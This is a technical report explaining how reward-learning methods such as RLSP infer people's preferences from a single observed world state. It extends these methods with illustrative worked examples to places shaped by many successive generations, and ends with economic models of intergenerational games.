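# Inferring preferences from a world built by many generations

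## How preferences are read from the state of the world today

Inferring preferences from the state of the world means working out what people want by examining the surroundings they have acted in, without watching or asking them. Machine learning researchers developed the method for household robots, which have to respect many wishes that nobody thinks to write down. In principle, it applies to anything people have shaped over time, such as a kitchen, an orchard, a street or a city. But streets and cities are mostly the work of many successive people who wanted different things, while the published methods deal with one person acting in one place over a known period. These methods are still the place to start, because their assumptions are explicit enough to change one at a time.

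The standard example comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019). Alice has been walking around a room for some time, and a fragile vase stands in the middle of the floor. A robot arrives, finds the vase whole, and is told to go to the purple door. The shortest path runs through the vase, and Alice forgot to say that she wants to keep it. The intact vase is still evidence that she does. If she were indifferent to it, she would probably have knocked it over on one of her own trips across the room, and if she wanted it broken, she would have broken it. The carpet is not evidence of what she wants, because it would look the same whatever she felt about carpets.

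Unlike the carpet, the vase takes effort to preserve. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), a plain-language account of the same work, points out that a vase stays whole in a busy room only if somebody is careful with it, and few of the preferences Alice might have would lead her to take that care. Dust, however, collects on the vase under almost any preferences, so the robot can learn almost nothing from a dusty vase. These inferences depend on knowing what would have happened anyway. A robot that did not know that dust settles by itself would conclude that Alice had gone out of her way to get a dusty vase.

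People seem to reason like this without training for it. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) describes a visitor who walks into a room, sees an elaborate house of cards and immediately moves more carefully. The visitor has probably never seen one before, but can infer that someone stacked the cards and would not have gone to that much trouble without caring about the result.

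### The terms

A *world state* is a full description of the surroundings at one moment, including where Alice is, whether the vase is whole, and how many apples are in the basket. The *observed state*, written $s_0$, is the one the robot sees on arrival. A *feature* is a property of the world state that a preference can be about, and $f(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$. A *reward function* gives each world state a number for how much an agent wants it. Here it is a weighted sum of features, $r(s;\theta)=\theta^\top f(s)$, so learning what Alice wants means learning the weights $\theta$. For example, if the features are "number of broken vases" and "standing at the purple door", with weights −2 and 1, then one time step with a broken vase cancels out two time steps at the door.

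These pieces are parts of a *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of the possible states, the actions available to the agent, the reward function, a number of steps $T$, and the dynamics $\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

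*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour or the traces of it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that infinitely many reward functions could account for the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good.

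To infer more, a method needs an account of how preferences lead to actions. Methods commonly treat people as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If one path is worth 2 units more than another, Alice takes it about seven times as often. If it is worth 0.1 more, she takes the two about equally often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, multiply the values by a coefficient $\beta$, which is high for someone who nearly always picks the best option and low for someone erratic. They also show that the formula describes the most random pattern of choice possible for an agent whose average reward must be within some fixed distance of the best.

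Researchers still commonly make this assumption. For example, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a Boltzmann policy to the actions of language models, with value as a linear function of features.

### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

Ordinary IRL needs a record of what the agent did. Shah and colleagues' method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), infers one agent's reward from a single observed state by considering every history that could have ended in that state.

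The ingredients are a model of Alice and a model of the world. For Alice, Shah and colleagues take a version of IRL from Ziebart and colleagues (2010) in which the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ is

$$\pi_t(a\mid s,\theta)=\exp\big(Q_t(s,a;\theta)-V_t(s;\theta)\big).$$

$Q_t$ is the value of the action, meaning the reward of the present state plus the value Alice can expect from the next state onwards. $V_t$ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of $Q_t$ over all actions, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule $\pi$ is her *policy*.

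Any one history, or *trajectory*, is a chain of states and actions from a start $s_{-T}$ to the present $s_0$. Its probability is a product: the chance of that start, times the chance of each action, times the chance that the world responded as it did. The robot saw none of this except the end, so the method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the right place:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0} p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

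The best estimate of Alice's reward is the $\theta$ that makes this sum largest.

Each simplification about Alice corresponds to a part of that expression. "One agent" is the single policy $\pi$, which generates every action in the chain. "Fixed reward" is the single $\theta$, which stays the same at every step. "Known horizon" is $T$, which sets how many steps Alice has been acting. It also sets how far ahead she was planning at each step, because the value of anything after time 0 is zero. The method also assumes that the dynamics $\mathcal{T}$ are known and that the features are given by hand. Shah and colleagues call these two assumptions unrealistic, but say they are necessary when $s_0$ is the only information available.

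The calculation is easy to do by hand for a room with only two states, vase intact and vase broken, which is smaller than any world in the paper. (The figures here are illustrative, not published results.) Alice starts with an intact vase. At each step she walks either round it or through it, and a broken vase stays broken, so the vase ends intact only if she walked round it every time. If she is indifferent, she is equally likely to do either at each step, and the vase survives three steps with probability 1/8. If she puts a weight of −2 on a broken vase, the formula gives about 0.85. The intact vase is therefore nearly seven times as likely if she cares about it as if she is indifferent. Over ten steps, the vase survives less than once in a thousand tries if she is indifferent and about 84 percent of the time if she cares, and the ratio rises to roughly 860.

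Finding the best $\theta$ in a larger world takes a search, and RLSP climbs the likelihood step by step along its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. The gradient has a convenient form:

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts}}p(\text{past}\mid s_0,\theta)\;\nabla_\theta\ln p(\text{past}\mid\theta).$$

The last factor is what ordinary IRL would compute if someone had recorded that past. RLSP has no such record, so it runs IRL on every possible history and averages the results, weighting each history by its probability given the observed state and the current guess at $\theta$. In a world without chance events, the IRL gradient for one history is the total of each feature along that history minus the total that an agent with the current $\theta$ would be expected to accumulate from the same start. In the two-state room with one step and a current guess of $\theta=0$,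 an indifferent agent breaks the vase half the time. The only history consistent with the observed state contains no broken vase, so the gradient is 0 − ½ and the weight on broken vases decreases.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, a further term corrects for luck. Alice did not know which outcome would follow when she chose her action, and without the correction the robot would mistake a lucky outcome for one she was aiming at.

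The average is infeasible to compute directly, because five possible actions over twenty steps already make about 95 trillion action sequences. Shah and colleagues use dynamic programming instead. Under the Markov property, all histories that reach the same state at the same time have the same probabilities for what happens next, so the algorithm can pool them. It works backwards from time 0 to find Alice's policy and the feature totals she could expect from each state. Then it works forwards from $s_{-T}$, tracking two quantities for each state at each step, the probability of being there and the accumulated gradient of all the histories that lead there. Dividing the second by the first at $s_0$ gives the average exactly. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially, but the algorithm still has to list every state, which confines it to very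 small worlds.

The likelihood can keep rising as a weight becomes more extreme. In the two-state room, a weight of −10 makes the intact vase more likely than −2 does, and −100 makes it more likely still. Shah and colleagues prevented this with a Gaussian prior, which specifies how plausible each weight is before anything is observed. They also tried sampling from the whole range of plausible $\theta$ instead of finding a single best value, but dropped this after initial experiments because it was slower and noisier. The spread of the samples would, however, show which preferences the observed state leaves open, which matters more as the history gets longer.

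### What the gridworld tests found

RLSP is awkward to test because a robot that pursues only the inferred reward will mostly stand still. The observed state nearly always scores at or near the top under that reward, since by assumption Alice was steering towards it. Shah and colleagues therefore added the inferred reward to a specified reward that left something out: $\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\theta_{\text{spec}}$, with $\lambda$ tuned to balance the two. They then measured how much of the true reward the robot earned in gridworlds, which are small boards of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time.

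They compared RLSP with three simpler policies. The first follows the specified reward alone. The second adds a penalty for any change in the features of the observed state. The third uses relative reachability (Krakovna and colleagues, 2018), which penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

| Gridworld | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
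|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple collection | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

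The plain vase room barely distinguishes the methods, since any penalty on change will save a vase. A better test is the toy train, which runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalised for change breaks the train at once, because a broken train stays in place. RLSP puts no weight on the train's constantly changing position, because no preference about position helps to explain the observed state.

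The apple world has three trees and a basket that was empty when Alice began and now holds two apples. The specified reward is zero. RLSP infers that apples in the basket are good and harvests more, while the penalty methods give the agent no reason to act.

The battery world has a train that stops after ten steps without a fresh battery. The world started with two batteries, and now one is left and the train is running. In the hard version, the specified reward covers only the purple door. RLSP infers from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wants the train to run, so it has the robot deliver the remaining battery. Both penalty methods treat that delivery as a side effect to avoid.

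RLSP also gives batteries a negative weight, as if Alice disliked them. The room looks almost the same whether she used up a battery to run the train or to get rid of the battery, so the method splits the explanation between the two motives. Apples still hanging on trees get a similar stray negative weight, and carpets get a small positive one because Alice's likely routes crossed them. These weights didn't spoil the robot's behaviour, which is what the tests scored. They matter more to anyone asking what Alice wanted, because the results table would look the same with or without them.

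RLSP failed in the room where the vase stands far from any route Alice would sensibly take. She never went near the vase, so its survival is no evidence that she cared about it, and RLSP gives broken vases a weight close to zero. That inference is correct given the evidence, but the robot's own route passes the vase, and the robot breaks it. An object can last because somebody looked after it or because nobody had a reason to go near it, and a method that infers preferences from effort can detect only the first cause.

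So far the robot knew exactly where Alice had started. When Shah and colleagues replaced that knowledge with a uniform distribution over all possible starting states, most results barely changed, but the robot now handled the far-away vase correctly. Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest path from there to her goal at the black door runs through the vase, so the intact vase is again evidence of her preferences. The robot also no longer inferred a spurious liking for carpets. It put less weight on apples in the basket, because one or two may have been there before Alice began, and those apples are not evidence that she wanted to pick any. This problem has larger consequences outside a gridworld.

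### The wrong horizon

Shah and colleagues then tested RLSP with the wrong horizon $T$. Too short a horizon hurt performance throughout, because one or two actions by Alice could have served almost any purpose. With too long a horizon, the robot learned more firmly what to leave alone, since a vase that has survived a hundred steps is better evidence of care than one that has survived ten. But it got worse at learning what to do. In the apple world, for example, it inferred that Alice had only a weak preference for collecting apples.

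Both effects occur because a longer assumed horizon means Alice passed up more opportunities. Passing up chances to break the vase suggests that she cares about it, while passing up chances to pick apples suggests that she cares less about having them.

The same basket of two apples can support opposite conclusions about whether Alice wants apples, depending on how long we assume she has been acting. Some rough arithmetic shows this, again with illustrative numbers and not published ones. Suppose that picking and carrying one apple takes five steps, that a keen picker uses 90 percent of her chances, and that someone wandering about with no interest in apples happens to complete a pick on 10 percent of them. If the horizon is ten steps, Alice had two chances and took both, which is 81 times as likely for the keen picker as for the wanderer. If the horizon is a hundred steps, she had twenty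 chances and took two. The probability of that is about 0.28 for the wanderer and about one in six quadrillion for the keen picker.

Inference failed differently in the battery world. With a horizon of a hundred steps, the only history that fits the observed state is one where Alice waited until the 98th step to give the train a battery, and hardly any reward function explains that behavior.

Shah and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that performance fell, at worst, to what the specified reward alone would have achieved. They also warn that this tolerance may be specific to gridworlds, since real people make long plans in layers and an observer may see only part of one. Somebody can usually say how long Alice has lived in a room, but the date of the first relevant choice behind a field boundary or a street plan is often unknown. The apple result means that a mistake about that date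 can make a strong preference look like no preference.

### The observed state as an implicit choice

Jeon and colleagues offer another way to read the same evidence. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of options, even when nobody states the options. Switching a robot off, for example, is a choice not to leave it on. Interpreting behaviour this way requires the set of options and a *grounding*, a rule that translates each option into something the reward function can score. Their example for the state of the world is a room where people can reach the same destination across a carpet or along a paved path beside it. If the carpet is pristine, people have in effect chosen the room with a clean carpet over the room with a trodden one.

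Formally, the options are all the states the room might have been in. The grounding $\psi(s)$ maps a state to a uniform distribution over the human trajectories $\xi$ that end in it, and the probability of the observed state becomes

$$P(s_0\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(s_0)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{s}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(s)}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

RLSP adds up the probabilities of the histories, whereas this formula averages their rewards inside the exponent and then compares the observed state with every other state. Jeon and colleagues describe the result as almost the same as the original, and for their carpet it may be, but in the two-state vase room the results are very different. With no preferences, every option has the same score, so an indifferent Alice leaves the vase whole with probability ½ whether she has been there for three steps or three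 thousand. An intact vase can then never favour caring over indifference by more than two to one, while RLSP reached 860 to one in ten steps. This formula leaves out how easily the world ends up in each state when nobody is steering it, which is a large part of the evidence for old things.

The implicit-choice reading is still useful because it makes us ask what the alternatives were. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set of options is risky, since nobody observes it and the robot may get it wrong. For example, someone who inherits a stone house has options like keeping it, altering it or pulling it down, rather than a choice among all possible houses.

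### Larger worlds

Lindner and Shah (2021) describe Deep RLSP, an attempt to infer preferences in environments beyond gridworlds. Nobody can list all the pasts of a large world, so the method uses two learned models to sample likely ones. An inverse policy takes a state and predicts the action that led to it, and an inverse dynamics model takes that state and action and predicts the previous state. Alternating between the two produces a trajectory that runs backwards from the observed state. The procedure has no built-in limit on how far back it can go, but each prediction is the input to the next, so errors can build up.

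The algorithm updates the reward by comparing two sets of simulations. It simulates backwards from $s_0$ to estimate what probably happened, and forwards to predict what an agent with the current reward would do. It then raises the weight of features that appear in the backward runs and lowers the weight of those that appear in the forward runs. When the two sets match, the gradient is zero and the updates stop. A neural network learns the features from data collected by an agent taking random actions, so nobody has to write them by hand. The experiments still relied on a ready-made simulator to run the world forwards.

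Lindner and Shah tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained policies to run or hop forward, then gave Deep RLSP a single state from one of them. For both main test robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged "hopper", it inferred that the robot should move forward, though the resulting policies did worse than policies trained on the true reward. For comparison, teaching the cheetah to run through human feedback had taken 750 human judgements between pairs of video clips. In another test, Deep RLSP used one state of the cheetah balancing on its front leg to learn a recognisable but clumsy version of the trick, with the head sometimes touching the ground. This task had no true reward, so Lindner and Shah judged the result by watching videos.

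A MuJoCo state also contains more information than a photograph. It includes the speed of every joint, so a single state of a running cheetah shows that the cheetah is moving forward. A wall or a hedge contains no such information about motion. Lindner and Shah doubt that their way of learning features and models would work in much bigger environments or on real robots.

These results date from 2019 and 2021, and later work has advanced the approach only in some respects. The most direct successor is *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), which drops the fixed horizon and sums over pasts of every length. It also allows the snapshot to be taken while the agent is partway through a task, and it provides a principled way to include beliefs about the starting state, which Deep RLSP lacks. This addresses the assumption that caused the problem in the apple world. The method still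 assumes that the state in the snapshot was produced by one agent with one aim.

Work on household robots mostly uses more evidence than a single state provides. The robot in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) combines the present arrangement of objects with earlier observations of the user putting things away. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) infers implicit preferences from a person's past behaviour and expresses them as short rules, such as peeling apples before serving them. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) focuses instead on features, describing people's arrangements by four considerations: where an item fits physically, how easily one can reach it, what it goes with, and where others would expect to find it. A planner guided by participants' own weightings of the four produced arrangements close to the ones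 those participants made. Using behaviour is sensible for household robots because they can observe the user, but the people who laid out an old street can no longer be observed.

### What the methods leave out

Shah and colleagues acknowledge most of the gaps. RLSP models one human, and they suggest treating an environment as the work of several people with different goals. Shah and Krasheninnikov also mention modeling one person whose task changes over time, with part of the reward shared and part individual. Both remain proposals for future work. Lindner and Shah list learning from an environment with several agents as an open question; in their experiments, the "human" and the "robot" were the same simulated body.

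People who share a place also limit one another's choices. Suppose a hedge stands at shoulder height because one neighbour wanted it over his head and the other wanted it gone. RLSP would try to explain the hedge by a single person who likes hedges at shoulder height, and there may never have been one. The same problem arises when someone works around a thing they dislike because somebody else has the power to keep it. The formula treats each action as Alice's free choice among everything the physics allows, and has no term for what other people would have let her do.

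A related error occurs when preferences change over time. Suppose Alice filled a room with furniture in her thirties and removed half of it in her sixties. If we assume a single $\theta$ for the whole history, we would wrongly conclude from the room that she had always liked furniture moderately.

Even with the correct value of $T$, the horizon causes a problem. RLSP treats the robot's arrival as the end of Alice's plans, so it interprets whatever state she has reached by then as something she wanted for its own sake. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it finds the rooms full of cardboard boxes and may infer that she likes living among boxes, when they are only a means to a move that hasn't happened yet. Half-finished building works would mislead the method in the same way.

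Finally, some things suit people even though nobody arranged them. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, for example, but RLSP would not infer this preference because human action did not put the oxygen there. Shah and colleagues, who give this example, think the limitation matters little for a household robot. It matters more for a valley or a coastline, where much of what the inhabitants value was there before people arrived.

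Without these assumptions, a method has to start from one observed state made by a succession of people over periods that nobody recorded exactly. Each person had their own reward function and acted on what the one before left behind. The method has to infer what the different builders wanted, who made which features, and how far any of this is evidence of what living people want. No published method appears to do all of this.

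## Describing the past as a series of builders

RLSP models the observed state as the result of a single policy, and so a single reward, running from the earliest moment to the present. For a farm or a street, we can divide that time into periods, each with its own people. A *builder* is any past actor whose choices changed or preserved the world state. A *generation* is a set of builders who act in the same period and share one reward function in the model, so it may last five years or two hundred. A *handover state* is the state that one generation leaves to the next.

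The likelihood below for such a world uses only the ingredients of RLSP. But the likelihood, the worked examples and their numbers were constructed for this report and are not published results.

### From one builder to many

Suppose $n$ generations acted one after another, and generation $i$ acted for $T_i$ steps with reward weights $\theta_i$. The state before any of them acted is $h_0$, and the state after generation $i$ acted is $h_i$. The final state, $h_n$, is the observed state $s_0$.

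The probability of a complete history is the same product as in RLSP, except that the policy switches at every handover. If we group the factors by generation and add up all the ways generation $i$ could have got from the state it inherited to the state it left, we get

$$q_i(h_i\mid h_{i-1};\theta_i)=\sum_{\text{paths from }h_{i-1}\text{ to }h_i}\ \prod_{t}\pi^{i}_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta_i)\,\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

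This is the RLSP likelihood for one builder with a known starting state. Under the Markov property, whatever happens after a handover depends on the past only through the handover state, so we can do the sum for each generation separately and then join the results:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)=\sum_{h_0,\dots,h_{n-1}}p(h_0)\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_i(h_i\mid h_{i-1};\theta_i),\qquad h_n=s_0.$$

For each possible series of handover states, the formula multiplies the probabilities that each generation turned what it received into what it passed on. It then adds up the products.

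If someone had photographed the site at every handover, the sum would have a single term, and we could study each generation separately. Without the photographs, our conclusions about one generation depend on our conclusions about the others. If the early builders probably left a bare field, then later builders must have put up whatever stands there now, so we learn more about the later builders.

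With $n=1$, the formula reduces to RLSP. Giving every generation the same $\theta$ does not exactly recover RLSP, because each generation may plan only as far as its own handover, while Alice planned to the end. RLSP also uses $T$ for both how long a person acts and how far ahead they plan. These have to be separate quantities here, since a mason with ten years of work left may plan for a century.

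### What passes from one generation to the next

A handover state has to contain everything that affects what the successors can do, including the buildings, the condition of the soil, the debts, the rights of way and any stock of cut stone. Suppose a covenant forbids the owners to demolish a house, and the model's state omits it. We would then wrongly conclude that the owners keep the house because they like it. The handover state does not include attitudes, so if children resemble their parents in what they want, the model needs a separate link between $\theta_i$ and $\theta_{i+1}$.

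Inheritance matters because building, maintaining and removing something cost different amounts. People who would never have built a stone barn may keep one for generations because it is useful enough and demolition is expensive. How much we learn from a surviving feature also depends on its *durability*, the probability that it survives one generation if nobody acts on it.

In this example, a stone wall has durability 0.99 and a thatched roof has durability 0.2. Maintenance costs 0.5 and guarantees survival, and nobody deliberately destroys either one. For people who value each at 4, maintaining the wall gains only 1 percent of 4, which is less than the cost, while maintaining the roof gains 80 percent of 4. With Boltzmann choices, people maintain the wall with probability 0.39 if they value it and 0.38 if they are indifferent. The wall survives about 99.4 percent of the time in both cases,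 so its survival is almost no evidence of what they wanted. The roof survives with probability 0.95 if people value it and 0.50 if they are indifferent. After five generations, the roof is about 24 times as likely to still be there if all five valued it as if none did.

Something that people have maintained is therefore better evidence of recent preferences than something of the same age that lasts without upkeep. Building the durable thing also took effort, but that effort is evidence about whoever built it.

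### A wall with no date

The smallest example with inheritance has two generations and one feature, a wall, which is absent at first. Each generation makes one choice. If it finds no wall, it can build one or leave the ground empty. If it finds a wall, it can remove it or keep it. Building reduces that generation's reward by 2, and removing reduces it by 3. A standing wall is worth +4 to a generation that likes it and −1 to one that dislikes it, and an empty plot is worth 0. Each generation considers only the state at the end of its own period. The wall never falls down by itself and needs no maintenance. We arrive after the second generation has acted, see a wall, and want to know whether that generation likes it. We do not know when the wall was built.

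With two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes the logistic function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the difference in value between the options. There are four cases.

- A generation that likes walls and finds none gains 4 − 2 = 2 by building, so it builds with probability $\sigma(2)=0.8808$.
- A generation that dislikes walls and finds none loses 1 + 2 = 3 by building, so it builds with probability $\sigma(-3)=0.0474$.
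- A generation that likes walls and finds one gets 4 by keeping it and −3 by removing it. The difference is 7, so it keeps the wall with probability $\sigma(7)=0.9991$.
- A generation that dislikes walls and finds one gets −1 by keeping it and −3 by removing it. The difference is 2, so it keeps the wall with probability $\sigma(2)=0.8808$.

People who dislike the wall usually keep it, because removing it would be more trouble than living with it.

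The handover state is either "wall" or "no wall", so the sum in the likelihood has two terms. Either the first generation built the wall and the second kept it, or the first left the ground empty and the second built the wall. The products below are rounded.

| First generation | Second generation | Built, then kept | Left empty, then built | Probability of a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| likes | likes | 0.8808 × 0.9991 = 0.8800 | 0.1192 × 0.8808 = 0.1050 | 0.9850 |
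| likes | dislikes | 0.8808 × 0.8808 = 0.7758 | 0.1192 × 0.0474 = 0.0057 | 0.7815 |
| dislikes | likes | 0.0474 × 0.9991 = 0.0474 | 0.9526 × 0.8808 = 0.8390 | 0.8864 |
| dislikes | dislikes | 0.0474 × 0.8808 = 0.0418 | 0.9526 × 0.0474 = 0.0452 | 0.0869 |

Next we need the probability of each row before we saw the wall. The prior is even, so the first generation likes walls with probability ½. The probabilities for later generations depend on the *persistence rate*, the probability that a generation shares its predecessor's attitude.

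If attitudes never change, only the top and bottom rows are possible, each with prior probability ½. The probability that the second generation likes the wall is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9850}{0.5\times0.9850+0.5\times0.0869}=0.92.$$

With a persistence rate of 0.9, the two rows where the generations agree have prior probability 0.45 each, and the other two have 0.05 each:

$$\frac{0.45\times0.9850+0.05\times0.8864}{0.45\times0.9850+0.05\times0.8864+0.05\times0.7815+0.45\times0.0869}=\frac{0.4876}{0.5658}=0.86.$$

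If the two attitudes are independent, all four rows have prior probability 0.25:

$$\frac{0.25\,(0.9850+0.8864)}{0.25\,(0.9850+0.8864+0.7815+0.0869)}=\frac{0.4678}{0.6850}=0.68.$$

Seeing the same wall raises our probability from 50 percent to between 68 and 92 percent, depending on an assumption about people we cannot observe. Most of the drop from 92 to 68 percent comes from the history in the second row of the table, in which somebody liked walls and built one, and the people who inherited it never wanted it but left it alone. A model with one fixed reward rules out that history from the start.

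The cost of removal matters just as much. If removal were free, a generation that disliked an inherited wall would keep it with probability $\sigma(-1)=0.27$ instead of 0.88. The answer for independent attitudes would then rise from 0.68 to 0.86, the same gain as raising the persistence rate from independence to 0.9. Anyone applying the model should estimate the cost of demolition first, because it is easier to find out than what past generations thought.

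### Where one generation ends and the next begins

The wall example assumed two generations. If the wall has no date, the number of generations is uncertain too, and it affects the answer. If attitudes never change, then after one generation a standing wall makes it 95 percent likely that people like walls. The figure falls to 92 percent after two generations and 89 percent after three, and in the very long run it settles at 78 percent.

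The opposite was true of the vase in Alice's room, where longer survival was stronger evidence that she cared about it, because a broken vase stays broken and every extra step was another chance to break it. A wall, however, can be rebuilt, and it is hard to remove once built. Among people who have always disliked walls, a generation without one builds it about 5 percent of the time, and a generation with one removes it only 12 percent of the time. Unwanted walls therefore accumulate until they stand in 28 percent of such places.

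The cautious approach is to give each possible number of generations a prior probability and average over them. Using many short generations leaves room for every change of taste, but each generation needs its own weights. With six features, ten generations already require inferring sixty weights from one observed state. Using few generations keeps the problem manageable but risks merging people who disagreed. Shah and colleagues' untested proposal for an environment with several creators is a compromise in which everyone shares the weights for what to leave intact, and only the weights for each person's task vary.

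The lengths of the periods should also be uncertain. When Shah and colleagues gave RLSP a wrong horizon and a known starting state, often no history of that length could lead from that state to the observed one, so they had to allow all possible starting states to run the test. Fixing the dates of a dozen handovers would risk the same failure in each period.

Handovers between builders can be placed at regular intervals, such as every thirty years, or at recorded events, such as a sale, a conquest or a new building code. Regular intervals are simple and don't depend on hindsight, but they can split a stable period or span a revolution. Recorded events are better candidates because the people in charge, or their reasons, probably changed at those moments, though written records cover official events better than slow shifts in taste. A family that farms the same way for three lifetimes could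 count as one generation in terms of its reward, even though each farmer planned only to the end of his own life. The date when preferences change can differ from the date when planning stops, so the model can treat them separately.

Real lifetimes also overlap. We can ignore this when one group clearly controls the site at a time, as when a single owner holds a house until death. Where control passes gradually, we can let the policy at time $t$ be a mixture,

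$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\sum_g w_g(t)\,\pi^g_t(a\mid s,\theta_g),$$

where $w_g(t)$ is the share of decisions that group $g$ makes at that time. The share of an older group falls as its members retire. This avoids an artificial break, but we then need some evidence about who held power when. Overlap also gives people a chance to persuade one another or to strike bargains, and a mixture of independent decisions leaves that out.

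#### Builders who act at the same time

The simplest way to model a generation is to pool everyone in it into one reward function. This is reasonable if the people wanted similar things or could compensate one another, because they would then tend to do what was best for the group as a whole. The alternative is to model the generation as a game in which each person has a separate reward function and responds to what the others are likely to do.

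The two models can disagree sharply about the same evidence. Suppose two neighbours would each value a shared well at 3, and digging it costs 4 to whoever digs. With a pooled reward, the well is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so they dig it with probability 0.88. In the game, each neighbour compares a personal gain of 3 with a cost of 4 and hopes the other will dig. If each correctly anticipates the other's probability of digging, each digs with probability 0.18, and they get a well only 32 percent of the time. Using the pooled reward, we would take the absence of a well as strong evidence that nobody wanted one, but in the game, two neighbours who both want a well fail to get one about two times in three.

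A game is the better model when one person pays for something many people enjoy, or when one person can veto what others want. But it is much harder to infer, because it needs a separate reward for each person and a description of what each person could do. Some games also have several stable outcomes, so the same preferences can lead to different streets. For a village of two hundred households, pooling people by role, such as landlords and tenants, may be the most detailed model the evidence supports.

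### What a generation plans for

The people in the wall example cared only about their own period. Many builders cared about what came later, and this changes what we can infer from the things they left. We can add to each generation's reward a value for the handover state:

$$C_i(h)=\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim B_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\theta')}\Big[\textstyle\sum_t r(s_t;\theta_i)\,\Big|\,h\Big].$$

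Here $\delta$ is how much generation $i$ cares about the next period, and $B_i$ is its belief about what its successors will want. The successors act on their own reward $\theta'$, but generation $i$ judges the results by $\theta_i$.

The formula covers three assumptions about how a generation plans. If $\delta=0$, it plans only for its own lifetime. If $B_i$ assigns probability 1 to $\theta'=\theta_i$, it plans for successors as if they shared its reward. If $B_i$ assigns more probability to some other reward, it plans for successors it expects to disagree with.

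We can apply all three to the first generation in the wall example, assuming it cares about a wall in the next period as much as in its own and ignores its successors' costs. Successors who like walls will keep an existing one with probability 0.9991 and build one with probability 0.8808 if there is none, so leaving them a wall raises the chance of a wall in their time by only 0.12. Successors who dislike walls will keep one with probability 0.8808 and build one with probability 0.0474, so leaving them a wall raises the chance by 0.83.

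| What the first generation plans for | Builds if it likes walls | Builds if it dislikes walls |
|---|---|---|
| Its own lifetime | 0.881 | 0.047 |
| Heirs with the same attitude | 0.922 | 0.021 |
| Successors with the opposite attitude | 0.995 | 0.042 |

People who like walls have the most reason to build them when they expect their successors to dislike walls. Those successors would never build a wall, but they will probably tolerate an existing one.

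#### Generations as players in a game

Economists have studied this kind of planning since at least 1968, when Phelps and Pollak's *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* modeled successive generations as players in a game about saving, in which no generation can bind later ones. Each generation cares about its descendants, but less than it cares about itself, so it weights present and future consumption by $1, b\delta, b\delta^2,\dots$ with $b$ below one.

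Under these weights, generations with the same preferences $\theta$ disagree about how much to pass on because they occupy different positions in the sequence. Take $b=0.5$ and $\delta=0.9$, which gives weights of 1, 0.45 and 0.405, and suppose three generations share a fixed stock, with satisfaction equal to the logarithm of consumption. The first generation cares almost equally about the second and the third, and would like the second to pass on 47 percent of what it inherits. The second generation cares much more about itself than about the third, and passes on only 31 percent.

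The disagreement can also be about what is worth having. In Persson and Svensson's *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (1989), a conservative government that wants low public spending knows that a government that favours higher spending will replace it. Spending ends up between the levels that the two would choose if each held power in both periods. If the conservatives are stubborn enough, they also borrow more than they would if they expected to stay in office, which leaves their successors less to spend.

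We would probably misread both results. The spending level matches neither government's wishes, like the shoulder-high hedge that suited neither neighbour. The debt is even more misleading. If we assumed that each government planned only for itself, we would take a large debt as a sign that the conservatives liked to spend, when they actually borrowed to keep later spending down.

Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, looked for this behaviour in 277 Swedish municipalities between 1974 and 1994, when all of them held elections every three years. He describes a trade-off in which a right-wing council restrains its successor by borrowing and cutting taxes, but leaves taxes too low now and too high later. A left-wing council has the opposite incentive and pays off debt so that its successors will spend more. In a rival model by Alberto Alesina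 and Guido Tabellini, governments disagree about what to spend on, such as defence or welfare, and any government that expects to lose borrows more because the repayments will come out of programmes it doesn't care about.

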